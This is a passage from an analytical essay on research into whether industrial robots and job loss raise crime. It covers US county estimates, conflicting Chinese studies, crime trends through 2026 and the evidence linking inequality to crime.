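Researchers estimate each American county's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, because nobody has counted the robots in each county. They start with figures from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, which reports how many robots each country has in each industry. If carmakers install 20 robots for every 1,000 of their workers, researchers add 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the exposure of a county where a tenth of the jobs are in carmaking, and none to that of a county without car plants.

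To rule out local causes, Liang and colleagues used a shift-share instrument, which predicted each county's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1975 and the spread of robots in nine European countries. Their main estimates use actual American exposure and cover only 2004 to 2010, because industry figures for American robots begin in 2004. For 1993 to 2010, they compared arrests directly with the predicted exposure. They also controlled for police spending, Chinese imports, welfare benefits, minimum wages and house prices.

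The table shows the change that went with one more robot per 1,000 workers.

| Years | Measure of robots | Share of adults in work | Property crime arrests | Violent crime arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2010 | Predicted from Europe | Down 0.3 points | Up 1.2 percent | No clear effect |
| 2004–2010 | Predicted from Europe | Down 1.1 points | Up 5.8 percent | No clear effect |
| 2004–2010 | Actual US exposure, year by year | Not reported | Up 4.6 to 5.6 percent | No clear effect |
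| 2004 and 2010 only | Actual US exposure | Not reported | Up 1.8 percent | No clear effect |
| 2011–2016 | Predicted from Europe | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In the main estimates, property crime arrests rose by about 5 percent. A long-difference model, which compares only the first and last years and so is less affected by temporary changes, gives a rise of 1.8 percent, which is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

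The two results may differ because the effect fades. From 1993 to 2010, property crime arrests were about 2.6 percent higher one year after an increase in exposure, 2.1 percent higher after two years, and 0.8 percent higher after four or more. Year-by-year estimates reflect the early rise, while a comparison over six years mostly reflects the smaller effect that remains. The early rise fits poorly with Cantor and Land's expectation that savings and benefits would delay any increase in theft.

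Smaller figures are also easier to reconcile with the number of jobs lost. Liang and colleagues defend their 5 percent figure by multiplying two earlier findings. They take a fall of 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the share of people in work from Acemoglu and Restrepo's results for the same years, and a 4 to 6 percent rise in property crime arrests for each point lost from Lin. This gives a rise in arrests of 2 to 6 percent. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's headline range of 0.18 to 0.34 points would give only 0.7 to 2 percent.

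The estimates for 2004 to 2010 also call for caution because that period includes a severe recession in which car sales collapsed. The car industry adopted more robots than any other, so counties that made cars were losing jobs to both robots and the recession. Controlling for house prices and nationwide economic changes would not remove the effect of a slump in one industry. When Liang and colleagues looked only at robots outside the car industry, or dropped the 5 percent of counties with the most exposure, their estimates for 2004 to 2010 rose to between 16 and 18 percent but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Over the longer period, both tests still show a clear rise in property crime arrests, so the car industry's slump can't be the whole explanation. An average increase of 1 to 2 percent for each extra robot per 1,000 workers seems the safest reading.

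### Could something else explain the arrests?

Arrests were not climbing in counties with many robots before the robots came, as they would have been if those counties had already been on a worse path. Liang and colleagues also checked whether robot use in 2004 to 2010 was correlated with changes in arrests between 1974 and 1980, or between 1984 and 1990. They found no correlation. If there had been one, it would have had to come from something else about those counties.

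In another test, the researchers randomly shuffled the growth of robots among industries 1,000 times, then did the same with the counties' industries. The real result for property crime was outside the range of results from the shuffled data, while the result for violent crime was within it.

Policing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Accounting for details such as patrol numbers, budgets and specialist units hardly changed the estimate, which went from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. Liang and colleagues also looked at crimes that victims had reported, whether or not anyone was arrested. Property crime rose by about 1 percent on this measure too, but this estimate is less certain.

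The labels on the two sets of results for reported crimes may have been swapped, however. The averages printed beside the results imply more than three violent incidents for every property crime, but American police normally record several times more property crime than violent crime. If so, the rise was in violence, not theft. Until this is resolved, the check on reported crimes deserves little weight, and the case against a policing explanation rests mainly on the controls for police resources.

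The results for 2011 to 2016 are less clear-cut than they first appear. By then robots no longer reduced employment. The estimated effect is close to zero, and its margin of error excludes a loss as large as the one in 2004 to 2010. Liang and colleagues suggest that workers had retrained, that jobs had shifted towards services, and that newer robots complemented human labour. They find it reassuring that the effect on crime disappeared at the same time, as it should if job loss was the cause.

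But the estimate for those years is a rise in crime of about 2 percent, with a margin of error from a 3 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. These data fit both no effect and an effect as large as before. They are consistent with the idea that robots raise theft only while they destroy jobs, but they don't establish it.

### Which crimes rose?

In the main estimates, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised arrests for burglary by 3.7 percent, for larceny (theft without a break-in or force) by 3.6 percent, and for vehicle theft by 14.8 percent. Larceny accounted for most of the extra arrests because it is so common, with 12 more per 100,000 adults, compared with about 5 for vehicle theft and 3 for burglary. Arrests for arson did not clearly change. The rise in burglary is evidence against the idea that unemployed people protect a neighbourhood by being at home, or at least suggests that a stronger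 motive to steal outweighed this protection.

Liang and colleagues infer from the contrast between property and violent crime that people were stealing to replace lost income. That is reasonable for theft, but robbery also brings in money, and arrests for robbery hardly changed. The margin of error allows a change of up to about 4 percent in either direction, which rules out anything like the near doubling of robbery among displaced men in Brazil. Perhaps Americans short of money preferred crimes with lighter sentences. For violent crime as a whole, the estimate is a rise of 0.9 percent, but the true figure could be as high as 5 percent, so the lack of a clear effect does not mean that violence rose less than theft.

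The increase extended beyond the men who had worked in the factories. Property crime arrests rose by 4.8 percent among men and 6.4 percent among women, unlike in Medellín, where nearly all the extra arrests after layoffs were of men. Property crime arrests rose by 6.6 percent among both 18- to 24-year-olds and 25- to 54-year-olds. Because the younger group already had a much higher arrest rate, it had about three times as many extra arrests per person. Few 19-year-olds have had a steady factory job long enough to lose it to a machine, and many more would have been looking for their first one.

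### One arrest for every 60 lost jobs

Liang and colleagues calculate that robots led to about one extra property crime arrest for every 60 workers displaced between 1993 and 2010. They divided the rise in arrests by the fall in the number of people in work. The figures for 2004 to 2010 alone give about one arrest for every 40 jobs lost. If each robot eliminates 5.6 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, the lower rate of one arrest per 60 jobs means roughly one extra arrest a year for every 11 robots.

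Many of the people arrested may never have held the lost jobs, so the ratio does not mean that one displaced worker in 60 became a thief. The range is about 170 to 240 extra arrests for every 10,000 jobs lost, which is more than the studies of mass layoffs found and less than the studies of whole states implied. This adds to the evidence that people who never appear in layoff records commit much of the crime.

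*Robots and Crime* gives the elasticity of arrests with respect to robot exposure as 0.02 to 0.03 in its introduction but 0.2 to 0.3 at its end. The abstract by Liang and colleagues matches the smaller figure. Average exposure between 2004 and 2010 was 0.57 robots per 1,000 workers. At about 5 percent more arrests for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, doubling that exposure would raise arrests by about 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.03. The larger figure is evidently a slip, and quoting it would overstate the effect tenfold.

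Liang and colleagues estimate that robots led to 47,319 extra property crime arrests nationwide from 2004 to 2010. Police made about 4.7 property crime arrests per 1,000 adults in a typical year of that period. Among roughly 230 million adults, that is about 1.1 million arrests a year, or 7.6 million over the seven years, so robots would account for about 0.6 percent of them. At $6,815 per offence, the extra crime cost $322 million, or around $50 million a year. Estimates of the total cost of crime in the United States start at $4.7 trillion a year, about 90,000 times as much.

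That $322 million could be too low or too high. It counts each arrest as one crime, although police recorded about six property crimes for every arrest in 2025. If crimes rose in proportion to arrests, the cost would be nearer $2 billion. The calculation also seems to count each year's new robots only once, as if their effect lasted a year at most. But it uses the larger of the two main estimates, and the smaller, long-difference estimate would cut the number of arrests to about 15,000. None of these changes would make robots a major cause of American crime in those years.

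### Do robots cost jobs everywhere?

The world had 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The paper warns against applying Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures to other countries or to future humanoid robots. Effects differed even among the eight European countries that Chen and Frey (2024) studied in *Robots and reshoring*. Robots generally reduced manufacturing employment, and total employment fell in the affected areas of Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. But Chen and Frey found no clear effect on total employment in Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland or Spain, where other industries seem to have made up for the lost jobs.

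Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, estimate that each robot there replaced about two manufacturing jobs. But total local employment did not fall, because business services hired more people, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026).

If robots raise theft by destroying jobs, they should have raised it in Italy and Britain, and much less or not at all in Germany and Spain. Norway would be an even better place to test this, because robots cut employment there and the Norwegian registers that Rege and colleagues used can already link a man's job to his criminal charges. Researchers could then check whether the people charged were the ones who had lost their jobs, which they can't do with American county data.

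### Two opposite answers from China

The research on crime and robots outside the United States comes mostly from China, and its findings conflict. Fang and Miao, in *Robot and Crime* (2025), found less crime where exposure to robots was higher, which they attribute to better job prospects for people with little education. Zhang and Zhang, in *The Dark Side of Automation* (2023), found more violent crime, property crime and fraud. The two studies used similar data for the same period, and Liang and colleagues, who describe both, could not explain why the results differ.

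Evidence on employment favours Zhang and Zhang. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) uses a national survey that followed the same people from 2010 to 2016. A one standard deviation increase in a city's exposure to robots cut a person's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points, or about 7 percent, and hourly earnings by 8 percent. The losses were concentrated among the less educated, whose prospects Fang and Miao believe improved.

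Fewer jobs do seem to mean more crime in China. *The Criminogenic Consequence of Export Slowdown* uses millions of court judgments to show that crime rose more in cities whose exports slowed more sharply. Job opportunities shrank in these cities, and the effect on crime was strongest in manufacturing regions with many young people, migrants and school dropouts. If losing factory jobs because of weaker foreign demand raises crime, losing them to robots is unlikely to lower it.

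Timing could explain part of the disagreement. The employment survey ended in 2016, while Fang and Miao credit robots with improving job prospects in the middle and late 2010s. Robots may have destroyed jobs at first and created them later, as they may have done in the United States. That would explain why Fang and Miao disagree with the employment research, but not why they disagree with Zhang and Zhang, who studied the same years they did.

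Household finances are another possible explanation. People who kept their jobs in the more exposed cities worked 8 percent longer hours, and Giuntella and colleagues found no clear change in annual earnings. Their earlier summary for VoxChina, *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, reports no sign that families cut their spending or saved less, though they did borrow more. *Robots and Informal Employment in China* estimates that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the share of informal employment by 1.16 percentage points as people moved out of formal jobs. It also reports that some wives and daughters went out to work. A family that can borrow or send another member to work may avoid running out of money for rent. This could weaken the link between robots and theft, but it doesn't explain why crime would fall below its earlier level.

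Surveillance cameras could make robots appear to reduce crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell much faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that is visible in public. To isolate the cameras' effect, they used the fact that cities with local camera manufacturers installed more cameras. Cameras are electronic goods, and China's electronics industry has more robots than any other industry except carmaking. The same cities may therefore have gained robots and cameras together, and a study that did not separate the two could attribute the cameras' effect to robots. Cameras are much less likely to make robots appear to raise crime, so they give more reason to doubt Fang and Miao's result than Zhang and Zhang's.

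Migration further complicates the comparison. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, found that migrants became a smaller share of the population in provinces with more robots, though other researchers have found that robots attract migrants. Migrant workers who lose a job in one city may go home, and any crimes they then commit will be recorded in a place with hardly any robots. On balance, an increase in crime seems more likely than a decrease, at least up to 2016, but neither Chinese result is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

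### Injuries, drugs and deaths

Robots make factory work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that a one standard deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year for every 100 American workers. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Robots as guardians*, estimate that a one standard deviation increase in China prevented 0.1 workplace accidents per 1,000 people a year, compared with an average of 0.122. Most of that reduction came from existing jobs becoming less dangerous, and very little from fewer people being at work.

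Gihleb and colleagues found more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems in US commuting zones with greater exposure to robots. In Germany, they found less physical strain and less disability but no clear effect on mental health. Robots did not reduce total employment in German regions, so the contrast suggests that the American harm came from job loss rather than from the robots themselves.

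Drug use and family break-up could both lead to theft. Liang and colleagues cite research by Massimo Anelli and others, who found that robots increased divorce in the United States. In Denmark, job loss raised crime about three times as much among single men. But nobody has yet measured how much of the rise in property crime arrests was due to either drug use or family break-up.

The research on deaths also casts some doubt on the finding that robots left violence unchanged. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American areas that automated to different degrees between 1993 and 2007, and found that automation raised the overall death rate of both men and women aged 45 to 54. It also reports increases in deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, heart and circulatory disease, and homicide, with patterns that vary by age and sex. Liang and colleagues' summary of the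 study includes the drug, suicide and heart disease results but omits the homicides, the only result that bears directly on violent crime.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because a study of arrests could easily have missed a modest increase in killings, perhaps one limited to certain age groups. Arrest figures leave out killings that the police never solve, which death records include. The years also differ, since the separate estimate for murder arrests covers only 2004 to 2010. That estimate is a rise of 2 percent, with a margin of error from a 3 percent fall to a 7 percent rise.

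## Why has crime sometimes fallen while unemployment rose?

Deep recessions in the United States usually haven't brought crime waves, even though most studies of workers and towns suggest that losing a job makes people more likely to steal. Property crime fell during the two sharpest rises in unemployment since 2000, and homicide was much lower at the end of the Great Depression than at the start.

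| Years | Unemployment, yearly average | Homicide rate | Property crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1940 | From about 3 to 15 percent, with a peak of 25 in 1933 | Down 30 percent | No national figures for 1929 |
| 1991–2001 | From 6.8 to 4.7 percent | Down 43 percent | Down 29 percent |
| 2007–2010 | From about 5 to nearly 10 percent | Down 16 percent | Down 10 percent |
| 2019–2020 | From 3.7 to 8.1 percent | Up about 30 percent | Down 7 percent |

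Hard times don't reliably reduce crime either. In *Do hard times spark more crime?* (Los Angeles Times, 2014), the criminologist Barry Latzer points out that crime rose or stayed high during the recessions of the 1970s and stayed low in the prosperous 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Downturns and Crime* (2011) reviewed the research and found no consensus on how unemployment and crime are related.

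### Fewer murders in the Great Depression

By 1932, an estimated 34 million Americans lived in households where nobody had a paid job. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Johnson, Kantor and Fishback, 2007), which counts people on emergency work schemes as unemployed, puts peak unemployment at 25.2 percent in 1933. The national homicide rate peaked the same year, then fell for the rest of the decade, even in 1938, when unemployment rose by almost five percentage points.

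In *Homicide Rates and Mortality Trends*, the historian Adler (2017) reports that the homicide rate fell 29.5 percent nationwide and 66.3 percent in Detroit between 1929 and 1940. He rejects two popular explanations, the end of Prohibition and the confidence that Franklin Roosevelt restored in government. Both date from 1933, and by then the homicide rate had already dropped by about a third in Detroit and New Orleans.

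Adler suspects that people could no longer afford some of their more dangerous habits. In New Orleans, deaths from cirrhosis fell by 34.7 percent between 1929 and 1940, although alcohol became legal again partway through, and fatal accidents fell too. Gun homicides fell by 64.1 percent, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the city's decline in killings. Adler suggests that fewer people could afford guns, so fights that would once have led to a shooting ended in broken noses and knife wounds. His evidence on gun prices is thin, since it comes from police reports of stolen handguns in one city. But if he is right, unemployment could have led to more fights and fewer deaths at the same time, and the homicide rate would be a poor measure of how violent people had become.

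Theft is harder to track, because the FBI began collecting police figures only in 1930. Johnson and colleagues used those early figures to compare 81 cities over the decade. When employment in a state was 1 percent higher, its cities had about 1 percent less property crime, which the researchers defined to include robbery. They adjusted for changes that affected every city in the same year. Higher employment was therefore associated with less property crime even in a decade when murder rates fell during mass unemployment.

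### How much did the economy matter in the 1990s?

Unemployment fell for most of the 1990s, so the great decline in crime that began then did not happen as people lost work. The decline is still a problem for the fiction because factories were automating during it. American industry added roughly one robot for every 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. If recorded crime responded as arrests did in the county research, those robots raised property crime by 1 or 2 percent, but property crime fell by 31 percent overall.

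In *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), the economist Steven Levitt argued that the strong economy had little to do with the fall in crime. He cited a typical published estimate that property crime rises by 1 percent for each extra percentage point of unemployment. Unemployment fell by about 2 points between 1991 and 2001, which could explain a 2 percent fall in property crime, but the actual fall was almost 30 percent. Levitt credited more police, more prisoners, the fading of the crack epidemic and the legalisation of abortion, though other economists still dispute the effect of abortion. He also pointed to the 1960s, when the economy boomed and crime soared.

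Levitt's calculation depends heavily on the choice of estimate and years. With Lin's higher estimate of 4 percent per point, the same fall in unemployment would explain 8 percent, or more than a quarter of the decline. Levitt's start and end years, 1991 and 2001, were also both recession years. Between 1992 and 2000, unemployment fell by 3.5 points and property crime by 26 percent, so at 4 percent per point the economy would account for over half of the drop. Levitt also leaves out the pay of unskilled workers, which Gould and colleagues found to matter more than unemployment in the long run. A strong economy also gives states more tax money for police and prisons, so some of its effect may be counted under the causes Levitt preferred. His conclusion is much safer for homicide, since American studies rarely find that unemployment has a clear effect on it.

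Nobody has fully explained what caused the decline. City Journal's *Crime and the Great Recession* credits imprisonment with a quarter or more of it, but the US prison population began to shrink after 2009 and theft kept falling. In *The ‘great American crime decline’*, Tcherni-Buzzeo counted 24 proposed explanations and found few convincing after researchers tested them.

### The crime wave that didn't come after 2007

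The recession that began at the end of 2007 is a better test, because unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points in three years. Lin's lower estimate is that property crime rises 1.8 percent for each point, which implies a 9 percent increase over that period. Lin's higher estimate implies 20 percent, and Levitt's typical estimate implies 5 percent. The recorded rates below come from the FBI.

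| | Property crimes per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Recorded in 2007 | 3,267 |
| Predicted for 2010, at 1 percent per point | 3,430 |
| Predicted for 2010, at 1.8 percent per point | 3,561 |
| Predicted for 2010, at 4 percent per point | 3,920 |
| Recorded in 2010 | 2,932 |

The estimates could still be right if something else was pushing crime down at the same time, but it would need to have cut property crime by 15 percent in three years for Levitt's figure to hold, by 18 percent for Lin's lower estimate and by 25 percent for the higher one. The largest three-year fall in the following decade was 15 percent, between 2016 and 2019, and falling unemployment may have contributed to that. An effect of about 1 percent per point of unemployment therefore fits this recession reasonably well, 1.8 percent is harder to reconcile with it, and 4 percent looks much too high. Lin's higher figure may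 still hold for factory workers, but many of the people who lost jobs after 2007 had worked in construction.

The total also combines crimes that fell by very different amounts. From 2007 to 2010, vehicle theft fell by 35 percent, partly because newer cars were harder to start without the key. Larceny fell by 8 percent and burglary by only 3 percent. Over the next six years, as people found work again, burglary fell by a third. We would expect this if unemployment had been keeping burglary up, though a single recession can't prove it.

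### How can both findings be true?

Research on layoffs and local job losses compares the amount of crime with what it would have been without them, while national statistics show only whether the total rose or fell. Suppose that better locks and alarms cut burglary by 20 percent in both Ashby and Corley, the imaginary furniture town and food town, while factory closures in Ashby push it up by 8 percent. Burglary then falls by 20 percent in Corley and by about 14 percent in Ashby (0.80 × 1.08 = 0.864), even though the closures caused some of Ashby's burglaries.

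Bennett and Ouazad's finding that layoffs made Danish men more likely to steal therefore doesn't contradict Levitt, who asked why total crime in the United States had changed so much. The robot research doesn't contradict him either, because it compared counties with one another in years when recorded property crime was falling nationwide.

This reasoning is risky because anyone can rescue a failed prediction by appealing to larger forces. The idea that job loss raises crime remains testable only if it implies that crime will rise more, or fall less, in places that lose more jobs. This has usually happened, both in the 1930s and in recent decades.

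But a recession may also reduce crime everywhere at once, which comparisons between towns can't detect. People go out less, drink less and own fewer new things worth stealing. The economist Christopher Ruhm, whom Adler cites, estimated that each additional percentage point of unemployment is associated with 1.9 percent fewer homicides. A five-point rise would mean a fall of almost 10 percent, more than half of the drop in the homicide rate between 2007 and 2010. But homicide rose in 2020, when that estimate implies it should have fallen.

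### Full houses and empty shops in 2020

Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to almost 15 percent in April, faster than in any earlier American recession on record. Over the whole year, the FBI's rates for larceny, robbery and burglary fell by 7 to 10 percent, but vehicle theft rose by 13 percent, aggravated assault by 12 percent, and murder by about 30 percent.

Job loss is unlikely to have been the main reason for the murders. By 2022 unemployment was back below 4 percent, but the murder rate was the same as in 2020. The pandemic had also closed schools and disrupted the courts, gun sales had risen sharply, and protests had followed the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

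The burglary figures are more informative because they allow a test of Cantor and Land's argument that people at home protect their property. *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026) separates burglaries of homes from those of other buildings in 17 cities. Between 2018 and 2025, home burglary was highest in 2018, while burglary of shops, offices and other buildings peaked in 2020, when many of them stood empty. By 2025, when far more people worked from home than before the pandemic, home burglaries were 45 percent below their 2019 level, while other burglaries were 1 percent above theirs. Doorbell cameras may explain some of the difference.

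Guarding therefore seems to matter, but an ordinary recession sends too few people home to have much effect. Unemployment rose five percentage points after 2007, but that left only about one more adult in 30 without work, which may be why burglary hardly fell. The 2020 lockdowns kept people with jobs at home as well. A city where machines did nearly all the work would be more like 2020, with most homes occupied all day and few people in the warehouses.

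### Record lows in 2025 and 2026

Unemployment edged up in 2025 while crime fell. Lopez and Boxerman found 21 percent fewer homicides than in 2024 across 35 US cities, or 922 fewer deaths. The FBI estimates that the national homicide rate fell 18.1 percent, to 4.1 per 100,000 people, tying 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since its estimates began in 1936. The property crime rate was less than half its 2007 level. Asher (2026), in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables*, calculates that property crime, burglary and robbery rates were all the lowest since at least 1960.

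The decline continued into 2026. In the first six months, murder was 23 percent lower than a year earlier in the FBI's preliminary figures, and Asher reports a 10 percent fall in property crime across 590 police agencies. However, the July 2026 edition of *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* shows that a few offences increased, with reported shoplifting up 4 percent, domestic violence up 8 percent and drug offences up 12 percent. People short of money might well shoplift, but larceny as a whole fell by 6 percent and robbery by 17 percent in the cities with figures, so there is little sign that people are generally turning to crime out of need.

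Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, the think tank that publishes the city figures, told the Associated Press that the cause of the fall in murder was "about as clear as a glass of milk" (ABC News, *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956*, 2026), though politicians have been quick to take credit for it. Gelb added that rates were falling in cities with very different economic conditions, which is a reason not to credit the job market either.

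### Has crime moved online?

Some thieves may have changed methods. The FBI's property crime total leaves out fraud, so recorded property crime falls if a burglar switches to credit card scams. Lopez and Boxerman say an annual national report that would include cybercrime and securities fraud is still only a proposal. The omission could be large, since fraud makes up more than two-fifths of the incidents that the national crime survey counts in England and Wales.

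The closest American figures are complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received about 207,000 in 2007, 304,000 in 2010 and 860,000 in 2024. The increase of 97,000 between 2007 and 2010 is much smaller than the fall in recorded property crime, which was nearly 800,000 offences. But most victims of online fraud never contact the centre. If only one in ten did, and that share stayed the same, the true increase would have been about 970,000, which is more than the fall in recorded property crime. Total crime for gain may therefore not have dropped during that recession.

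Even so, online crime can't explain most of the long decline. Property crime had already fallen by 29 percent by 2001, when the complaint centre was a year old and few people shopped or banked online. Murders can't move online. Probably few of the new fraudsters are Americans who lost their jobs, because gangs abroad run a large share of these schemes. Police statistics probably exaggerate how far crime has fallen, but that doesn't mean displaced workers are committing a wave of unrecorded crime.

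### Los Angeles after the forecast

When Mike Davis drew his cyberpunk map of Los Angeles in 1992, the city had nearly 1,100 homicides, in one of the most violent years in its history. In 2019, the year the map was meant to show, it had about 260, despite having half a million more people. Davis was right to worry about factory work, since Los Angeles County lost more than half of its manufacturing jobs over that period. The planners' forecast he quoted, of 10 to 12 percent unemployment, came true for only a few years, mostly after the 2008 financial crash. In 2010 the county's unemployment rate was above 12 percent, and the city had fewer than 300 homicides for the first time in over 40 years. Even if Davis had known exactly how many jobs would be lost, he could not have predicted from that whether the murder rate would rise or fall. Homicides rose again after the pandemic began, to around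 400 in 2021, but that was still well under half the 1992 figure.

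## Does inequality raise crime apart from unemployment?

Inequality could lead to crime even if everyone had a job. In *Neuromancer*, the family that owns the artificial intelligence lives in a private villa in orbit while Case sleeps in a rented capsule, and Mike Davis's map of Los Angeles had gated suburbs a short drive from the poorest districts. Rich neighbours have more to steal, which makes theft more rewarding in Becker's model. Their success may also embitter people who have no honest way to match it, as strain theory predicts.

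### Inequality, poverty and deprivation

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is the average gap between any two incomes divided by twice the average income. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to almost 1, when one person in a large population has everything. When there are only two income levels, the Gini equals the poorer group's share of households minus its share of income. Suppose a town has ten households, and eight earn $30,000 a year while two earn $120,000. The eight are 80 percent of the households and get 50 percent of the income, so the Gini is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Researchers often multiply the Gini by 100, which makes this 30 points.

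Poverty means having less than a set threshold. *The Poverty-Crime Nexus Revisited* (Dunn, 2023) distinguishes an absolute threshold, such as the World Bank's $1.90 a day at 2011 prices, from a relative one, such as half the national median income. Relative deprivation means having less than the people you compare yourself with. Some sociologists use the term only for the resentment this causes, but income records don't measure resentment, so economists often use the Yitzhaki index. For each household, they add up how much more every richer household earns and divide by the total number of households. Each of the eight poorer households in the example scores 2 × $90,000 ÷ 10, or $18,000.

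The table shows how these measures can move separately, if a household needs $28,000 to get by.

| | Eight households earn | Two households earn | Gini | Households below $28,000 | Deprivation of a poorer household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30,000 | $120,000 | 0.30 | 0 | $18,000 |
| All incomes double | $60,000 | $240,000 | 0.30 | 0 | $36,000 |
| Only the rich gain | $30,000 | $240,000 | 0.47 | 0 | $42,000 |
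| The rich gain and the rest lose | $27,000 | $132,000 | 0.35 | 8 | $21,000 |

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rises most when only the rich gain, even though nobody becomes poorer. If inequality and poverty both rose in a town, researchers who found more crime there could not tell which was responsible.

### Are unequal places more violent?

In American cities, inequality seems to be more closely associated with violence than with theft. *Inequality And Crime* (Kelly, 2000) compared urban counties and found an elasticity of violent crime with respect to inequality above 0.5, so a rise in the Gini from 40 to 44 points would be associated with more than 5 percent more violence. Inequality had no effect on property crime, which depended on poverty and policing. This result is hard to reconcile with Becker's model, in which richer targets should increase theft more than violence.

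The economists Pablo Fajnzylber, Daniel Lederman and Norman Loayza found a similar link across countries in 2002. One more Gini point went with roughly 1.5 to 8.5 percent more homicides, judging by their coefficients as quoted in *Inequality and Crime in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Schargrodsky and Freira, 2023). Fajnzylber and his colleagues also found more robbery in unequal countries, but they didn't study burglary or ordinary theft.

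But Colombia differs from Denmark in much more than its income distribution. If weak courts or a violent history make a country both unequal and dangerous, comparing countries will make inequality appear to cause crime that it didn't. One remedy is to control for fixed effects, which means comparing each country with itself at other times to remove the effect of anything permanent about it. Fajnzylber and colleagues had done this, but for 37 countries at most. In *Inequality and violent crime*, Neumayer (2005) did the same for robbery and violent theft between 1980 and 1997. In 33 of the countries they had used, one more Gini point was still associated with 2 to 3 percent more robbery. When Neumayer widened the sample to 50 and then 59 countries, the figure fell to just over 1 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

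Inequality could still have an effect, since the margin of error for the 59 countries runs from a fall of about 0.5 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. Neumayer accepts that inequality changes slowly within a country, so there may have been too little change to measure. He replies that other slow-moving factors, such as the share of women in the labour force, still showed a clear effect. In the 50 countries, the evidence was slightly stronger for unemployment than for inequality. Each extra point of unemployment went with about 3 percent more robbery, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

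Newer figures don't settle the dispute. Schargrodsky and Freira used homicide rates for 125 countries from 1995 to 2017. A Gini coefficient ten points higher, about the gap between Germany and the United States, was associated with 8.4 more homicides per 100,000 people, but only 4.3 more once they allowed for differences between continents. Because some countries had only one or two years of data, the researchers could not compare each country with itself over time, as Neumayer did. Other differences between countries on the same continent could explain some of the remaining 4.3.

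Schargrodsky and Freira also used surveys of victims in 44 countries, where a Gini ten points higher was associated with an extra 2.6 percent of households reporting a crime in the past year. The surveys cover 63,120 people, but everyone in a country shares the same Gini, so there are only 44 cases to compare. When they allowed for this and adjusted for other factors, the link was no longer statistically significant.

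### What the reviews found

*Poverty, Income Inequality, and Violent Crime* (1993) collected 76 simple correlations between violence and either poverty or inequality, and 74 were positive. The link is much weaker after allowing for other causes. Pazzona (2024), in *Revisiting the Income Inequality-Crime Puzzle*, combined 1,341 estimates from 43 studies in economics journals and put the partial correlation, which allows for the other factors in each study, between 0.007 and 0.123. Squaring the higher figure gives 0.015, so inequality would explain at most 1.5 percent of the variation in crime that those factors leave unexplained.

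A blog review, *The effect of inequality on crime* (2024), objects that Pazzona left out criminology journals, where three earlier reviews had found stronger correlations. It also reports that, among the economists' studies, those that controlled for unemployment found a larger effect of inequality, while those that controlled for income or poverty found a smaller one. The effect of inequality therefore probably doesn't just reflect unemployment, though it may partly reflect poverty.

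Poverty and inequality are hard to separate because relative poverty rises and falls with the Gini, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 105 countries in Dunn's study. Both absolute and relative poverty were associated with more homicide, mugging, theft and violence by men against their partners. Dunn also found a weakness in earlier studies in which the effect of inequality shrank dramatically after researchers controlled for poverty. Those studies used infant mortality to measure poverty. Infant mortality follows relative poverty more closely than absolute poverty, so controlling for it may have removed part of the effect of inequality.

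*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Income Inequality and Crime in Europe* (2022) found a significant link between inequality and crime in eastern and northern Europe, but little or none in the west and south. It suggests that welfare states soften the effects of poverty. That may explain why the link is weak across Europe as a whole, but it doesn't explain the regional pattern, because the Nordic countries have some of the most generous welfare states in the world.

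### The rich next door

Comparisons of whole places have another flaw, which Niknami, in *The Effect of Relative Income on Crime*, calls the aggregation problem. An unequal town can have more crime than an equal one with the same average income, even if nobody cares what the neighbours earn. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of people on $10,000 a year commit crimes, 4 percent of those on $30,000, and 2 percent of those on $50,000. If everyone in a town earns $30,000, 4 percent offend. If half earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000, 6 percent offend. If the crime rate instead fell more between $30,000 and $50,000 than between $10,000 and $30,000, the unequal town would have less crime.

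To avoid this, Niknami followed about 290,000 Swedish men aged 25 to 65 during the 1990s and used the Yitzhaki index to measure how far each man's income fell below that of richer people in his municipality. With the man's own income held constant, a one standard deviation increase in that gap raised his chance of committing a property crime by about 9 percent. Only about 0.5 percent of the men were convicted of a property crime each year, so the increase amounts to 4 or 5 more offenders per 10,000 men. Most of the effect came from men who were under 40, had little education or had offended before.

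Niknami found little sign of more violence, the opposite of what Kelly found in American counties. The Swedish result is better evidence about inequality itself, because it separates a man's own income from his neighbours'. It may not apply to a country with more guns and deeper poverty, though. The gap in earnings before tax mattered more than the gap in disposable income. Niknami suggests that earnings are a clearer sign of status. If so, redistribution might do little to reduce this kind of crime.

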